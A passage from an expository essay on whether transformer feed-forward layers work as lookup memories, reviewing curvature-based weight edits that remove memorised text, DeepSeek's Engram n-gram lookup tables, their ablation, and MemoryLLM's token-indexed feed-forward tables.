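A defender of the memory view can reply that neurons with no token content are rare. Stolfo and colleagues studied six entropy neurons among the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, and five token-frequency neurons in Pythia 410M. These small numbers are consistent with most neurons supplying content. They understate the neurons' importance, since one of the six can greatly reduce the model's confidence on repeated text. However, models perform only slightly worse without LayerNorm, which suggests that they can largely do without these neurons on ordinary text.

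Neurons that remove information are the majority in the plain models that Oh and colleagues trained, so the same reply doesn't work for them. A better reply is that a value can remove some of what the neuron reads and still add something new. For instance, the neuron might replace a word's general meaning with a more specific one, which would be compatible with memory.

Neurons with closed gates are harder to fit into the memory view. In gated models, they systematically subtract part of the input, and together they account for most or all of the average shrinkage. If the layer were a lookup table, entries that don't match the input should contribute nothing, or at most random interference. The layer's output is still a sum of values weighted by activations, but this part of the sum comes from entries that the model hasn't retrieved, according to the usual interpretation of the gate.

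## Whether stored knowledge can be separated from the rest

If lookup and computation are separate mechanisms in a model, it should be possible to remove one and leave the other working, or to move stored knowledge into a separate component. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tried the first approach by editing feed-forward weights to remove memorised text. DeepSeek and Apple tried the second by building models in which lookup tables do some or all of the feed-forward layers' work.

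### Sorting weights by how many inputs use them

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues sort the weights of a feed-forward layer by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. In a well-trained model, a small change of size t in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½ct², so the change has almost no effect on the loss if c is close to zero.

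Earlier studies had linked memorised examples to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can ruin an exact recitation. Averaging over many examples reverses this link. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and zero for 9,999 other texts, its average is 0.01. A direction that matters slightly for every text, with a curvature of 1, has an average of 1. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected recitation to depend on directions with low average curvature.

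They estimated the averages from about 20 million tokens of text, using an approximation called K-FAC. It splits a weight matrix W into terms that each read one input direction v_j and write one output direction u_i:

W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.

The curvature of each term is roughly λ_i μ_j, where λ_i is the average squared gradient of the loss along u_i and μ_j is the average squared size of the inputs along v_j. A term ranks high if v_j is common in the inputs and changes along u_i often affect the prediction.

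The edit keeps the highest-ranked terms that together make up 60% of the total curvature and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to W_up and W_gate in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer OLMo-2 7B. If the layer is viewed as a key-value memory, this changes the keys but not the values. All the neurons remain, but they respond much less to features that few texts use.

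### What the edit removes

To measure recitation, the researchers collected training passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. They also included famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit. The table compares these with some of their other tests.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Completing quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
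| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| The same trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also did some general harm, but that harm can't explain why recitation nearly vanished while logical reasoning survived. The two trivia rows are especially useful because they contain the same kind of question and differ only in the source of the answer. The edited model can still find an answer in a text much better than it can recall one.

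Curvature may not be essential to this result. Removing the smallest components from an ordinary singular value decomposition of the weights, which ignores the loss, left 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, at a similar perplexity. In a smaller, one-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit did better on quotations, leaving 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the ordinary decomposition.

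Merullo and colleagues got the cleanest separation in an image classifier. They trained it with random labels on 10% of its images, which it could learn only by storing them. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. For the randomly labelled images, the network had evidently learned both a general way to recognise the object and a stored label that overrode it.

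### Why arithmetic falls with the facts

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model could still plan the solution. It repeated the original model's working exactly, including 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The model may have memorised arithmetic problems much as it memorises facts, or it may calculate using precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Sums and memorised text both activate the low-curvature directions more strongly than ordinary text does, but we would expect this under either explanation.

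Average curvature depends on how often the model uses something, not on how it works. If a direction has a curvature of 10 on one text in a thousand and zero on the rest, its average is 0.01, the same as for the memorised passage in the earlier example. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B help add any two numbers in their range, but most text contains no sums, so an edit of this kind could easily damage them even if they follow a rule. It could also damage the late heuristic neurons that help select an answer.

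The results for facts support this interpretation. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive, fell by 78%. The researchers ordered the relations using a measure from an older model, which tracks frequency only roughly. A country's largest city is no more computable than a company's chief executive, so the edit seems to separate information by how common it is rather than by whether it is stored or computed.

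Knowing which sums fail would help. If the edit had erased stored sums, common ones should survive more often than rare ones, as with the facts. If it had damaged a method that builds numbers from periodic parts, wrong answers should often share some property with the right one, such as the last digit. The answer 220 shares its last digit with 260, but one example is weak evidence.

BalancedSubnet, a more selective method, did much less damage to arithmetic. It learns which weights to switch off to remove a given list of passages. It reduced recitation of comparable passages to 6.0% while leaving GSM8K at 61.0% and PopQA at 77.9%. However, it left 60% of the quotations intact, and the edited model often produced nonsense where the original would have recited. Particular passages can therefore be removed without much loss of arithmetic, but nobody has shown that this is possible for memorised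 text in general.

### A table beside the experts

Another approach is to give the model a separate place to store knowledge, rather than removing what it has stored. Cheng, Tian and colleagues argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) that transformers waste their early layers on rebuilding fixed phrases because they have no built-in way to look anything up. DeepSeek's Engram adds a very large lookup table of short token sequences.

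At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple". There are about 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, far too many to give each its own row, so Engram uses hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn a sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row number, so Engram applies eight different functions to each sequence, and two sequences are unlikely to match on all eight. It then joins the retrieved rows into one vector e.

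So far nothing depends on the wider context. "Princess of Wales" retrieves the same rows in a biography and in the name of a pub. The next step compares the rows with the residual stream h, which already contains information from earlier in the text:

α = sigmoid(h · W_K e / √d).

Engram first scales h and W_K e to a standard size. The sigmoid function turns the result into a number α between 0 and 1, and the model adds α W_V e to the stream, along with a small correction that mixes neighbouring positions. If the retrieved content doesn't fit the context, α can be close to zero. In the examples Cheng and colleagues show, α is highest at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

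The rest of the model is a mixture of experts, in which many small feed-forward networks replace each large one and a router selects a few of them for every token. Most parameters are therefore idle for any given token, and the designers can divide the idle ones between experts and table rows without changing the amount of calculation per token. In models with up to 9.9 billion parameters, giving the table 20% to 25% of the idle parameters worked best. In the 9.9-billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. When the table got about 60%, the model did roughly as well as one with no table, and with larger shares it did worse.

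This shows that a table can do some of the experts' work with less computation, but it can't take over all of it. The best split between table and experts measures where the next parameter is most useful, not how much of an ordinary layer is lookup. A table row needs almost no calculation, so it can be worth having even if the experts rarely did the same job.

### More reasoning, hardly more facts

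Cheng and colleagues trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 selectable experts in each layer. The other had 55 and a 5.7-billion-parameter table that feeds into layers 2 and 15.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about lesser-known subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
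| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |

The lookup table helped least on the two tests closest to plain recall, where one might expect it to help most. Cheng and colleagues propose that the table saves the early layers work, which leaves more of the network for harder problems.

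As an example of that work, they cite an earlier study of how a model recognises "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the first layers represent the country of Wales, the next few represent a royal title, and the model does not identify Diana until layer 6. A table can supply some of this information as soon as the phrase ends.

Two measurements fit this account. Predictions read from early layers with the logit lens are closer to the final prediction in the model with the table than in the model without it. At the ends of names, the representations at layer 5 of the model with the table most resemble those at about layer 12 of the other model. Neither measurement shows that the table replaces work the early layers would otherwise do, since it might only add information about the next token that the logit lens can read. The logit lens is also least reliable in these layers.

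The best position for the table is better evidence. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single table helped most at layer 2 and less the later it was placed after that, which makes sense if it replaces work the model would otherwise do early. Layer 1 was slightly worse, probably because the gate needs some context to weigh what the table returns. But the early work involves attention as well as feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't show how much of it was feed-forward lookup.

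### Switching the table off

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table's output in the trained model, it kept 29% to 44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge and 81% to 93% on tests of reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. The curvature edit produced much the same division. The researchers concentrated on these two kinds of test because a model that suddenly loses its table may fail at complex tasks for many reasons.

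The loss of facts when the table is removed is surprisingly large compared with the small gain from having it. The model scores 50.7 on TriviaQA with its table, and the model trained without one scores 48.8. Removing the table leaves only 29% of the 50.7, or about 15. The table must therefore have taken over much of what the experts would otherwise have learned, or become necessary for reaching it. So stored knowledge can move between feed-forward weights and a literal table, at least when the model trains with the table from the start.

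DeepSeek has since used the design at full scale in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). The tables now cover sequences of up to four tokens. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row of the tables to zero, accuracy on PopQA fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar table, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 26.7%.

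Even so, many facts are stored outside the tables. Without any table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still answered 68.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, down from 82.8%. PopQA asks about more obscure subjects, which suggests that the rest of the network stores well-known facts and relies on the tables for rare ones. Chen and colleagues tested only knowledge, so their results don't show whether removing the tables harms reasoning.

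They also found that the gate, which controls how much a row is used, depends heavily on context, even though the row itself is pure lookup. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate opened to only 0.035 at "The" but to between 0.20 and 0.26 on the pieces of "Pianoplayers". The same row can also matter in one sentence and not in another. By their measure of gate strength, a row for "a good" counted 57 times as much in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

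Extra lookups can also lower accuracy. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a lookup memory to existing Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 46% to 53% on questions about laboratory protocols but fell from 63% to 56% on one test of understanding molecules.

### When the table holds only noise

A model can depend on a table that contains no knowledge. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) adapted Engram to a model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, each a small patch. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Every version with a table did worse than the plain model, which had an FID of 2.02.

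In one version, they filled the table with random numbers and kept it fixed while the rest of the model trained. This model's FID was 2.53, only slightly worse than the 2.43 of the same model with a learned table. Yet switching off the pathway in the model with a learned table raised FID from 4.89 to 115, both measured on a smaller sample of images.

A random table still gives every short sequence its own code, and the trained weights after it can learn to use those codes. Garcia and colleagues' hand-built memory works in a similar way, with random reading weights and all the facts in W_down. The result calls for caution in interpreting ablations, because a model that collapses without a component may have lost a signal it was trained to rely on rather than knowledge stored there.

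There is some evidence that the contents of lookup tables matter in language models. Chen and colleagues compressed the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to about one bit per number, which makes the contents less precise but leaves every lookup in place. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 for the most popular. Using the compressed rows only to compute the gate did no measurable harm, so the loss came from the content the rows supply. Pictures of things like goldfish and volcanoes contain repeated textures but nothing like an author's name, which may be why a learned table adds so little to image models.

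### Feed-forward layers that see one token

*MemoryLLM* goes further than Engram and turns every feed-forward layer into a table. Each layer reads only the original embedding of the current token, x₀, and not the residual stream:

x_next = x + (output of the attention layer) + FF(x₀).

The word "bank" therefore produces the same feed-forward output in every sentence, and only attention can distinguish a river bank from a savings bank. Since the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, one can compute the feed-forward output for each one in advance, save the results and discard the feed-forward weights.

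This is literally a lookup table, but its entries are not independent. The largest model has 1.2 billion parameters, while its full table would contain about 6.3 billion numbers, so training can't have set each one independently. Tokens of a similar kind, such as personal names, places or punctuation marks, tend to activate similar neurons.

The restriction is costly. The table below shows perplexity after training on 50 billion tokens.

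| Model | Parameters | Web text (C4) | Wikipedia (Wikitext-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 265 million | 23.19 | 32.22 |
| Feed-forward layers as token tables | 737 million | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| Ordinary, same size | 737 million | 19.73 | 25.49 |

The model with token tables has 12% higher perplexity on web text and 18% higher perplexity on Wikipedia than an ordinary model of equal size. It achieves only about a third of the large ordinary model's improvement over the small one. Most of the benefit of the ordinary model's additional parameters therefore seems to require context, although the gap narrows with longer training.

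A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM restores access to context. It moves three eighths of each layer's feed-forward parameters into a linear module, with no neurons and no σ, that reads the residual stream. The rest remain as a token table. With about 1.2 billion parameters and 150 billion training tokens, it nearly matches an ordinary model. For predicting ordinary text at this scale, a token table, a matrix and attention can therefore replace most of what nonlinear feed-forward layers provide. This agrees with the results of replacing single layers with a matrix, and the same harm to rare inputs such as sums might not show up in average perplexity.

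*MemoryLLM* also reports that the tables matter more for recall than for reasoning. Halving their contribution cut accuracy on one set of elementary science questions from 52% to 32%, but on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, only from 52% to 50%. Winogrande has two options per question, so accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall. The result for PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, is more convincing because accuracy began at 70% and fell only to 68%. The evidence for a division between recall and reasoning is weaker here than in the curvature edit, where the reasoning scores were well above chance.

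### What a replacement can show

Even if a table can replace a layer without loss, the layer itself may not have worked by lookup. The larger of two digits, for example, can be found either by comparing them or by looking up the pair in a table. Engram and MemoryLLM are even weaker evidence about ordinary layers, because the rest of the network is trained with the table in place. Attention may learn to do what the feed-forward layers would have done, and the remaining experts may specialise differently.

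In these designs, facts about rare subjects and the recognition of fixed phrases seem easy to move into a table, while work that depends on context seems harder to move. Ordinary feed-forward layers are therefore unlikely to be tables indexed by the current token or the last few tokens. They may still look things up with richer keys, built from the context that attention has gathered. MemoryLLM excludes such keys by design, so its poor results are evidence against token-indexed tables but not against memory in general.

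Comparing the neurons in Cheng and colleagues' two models could show more about ordinary feed-forward layers. The models were trained on the same data, had almost the same architecture, and differed mainly in whether they had the table. If the early feed-forward layers of the model without the table contain many neurons for particular names and phrases, and those of the model with the table contain far fewer, those neurons were probably doing the lookup that the table took over. If both models have about as many, the table's benefit must come from something else.
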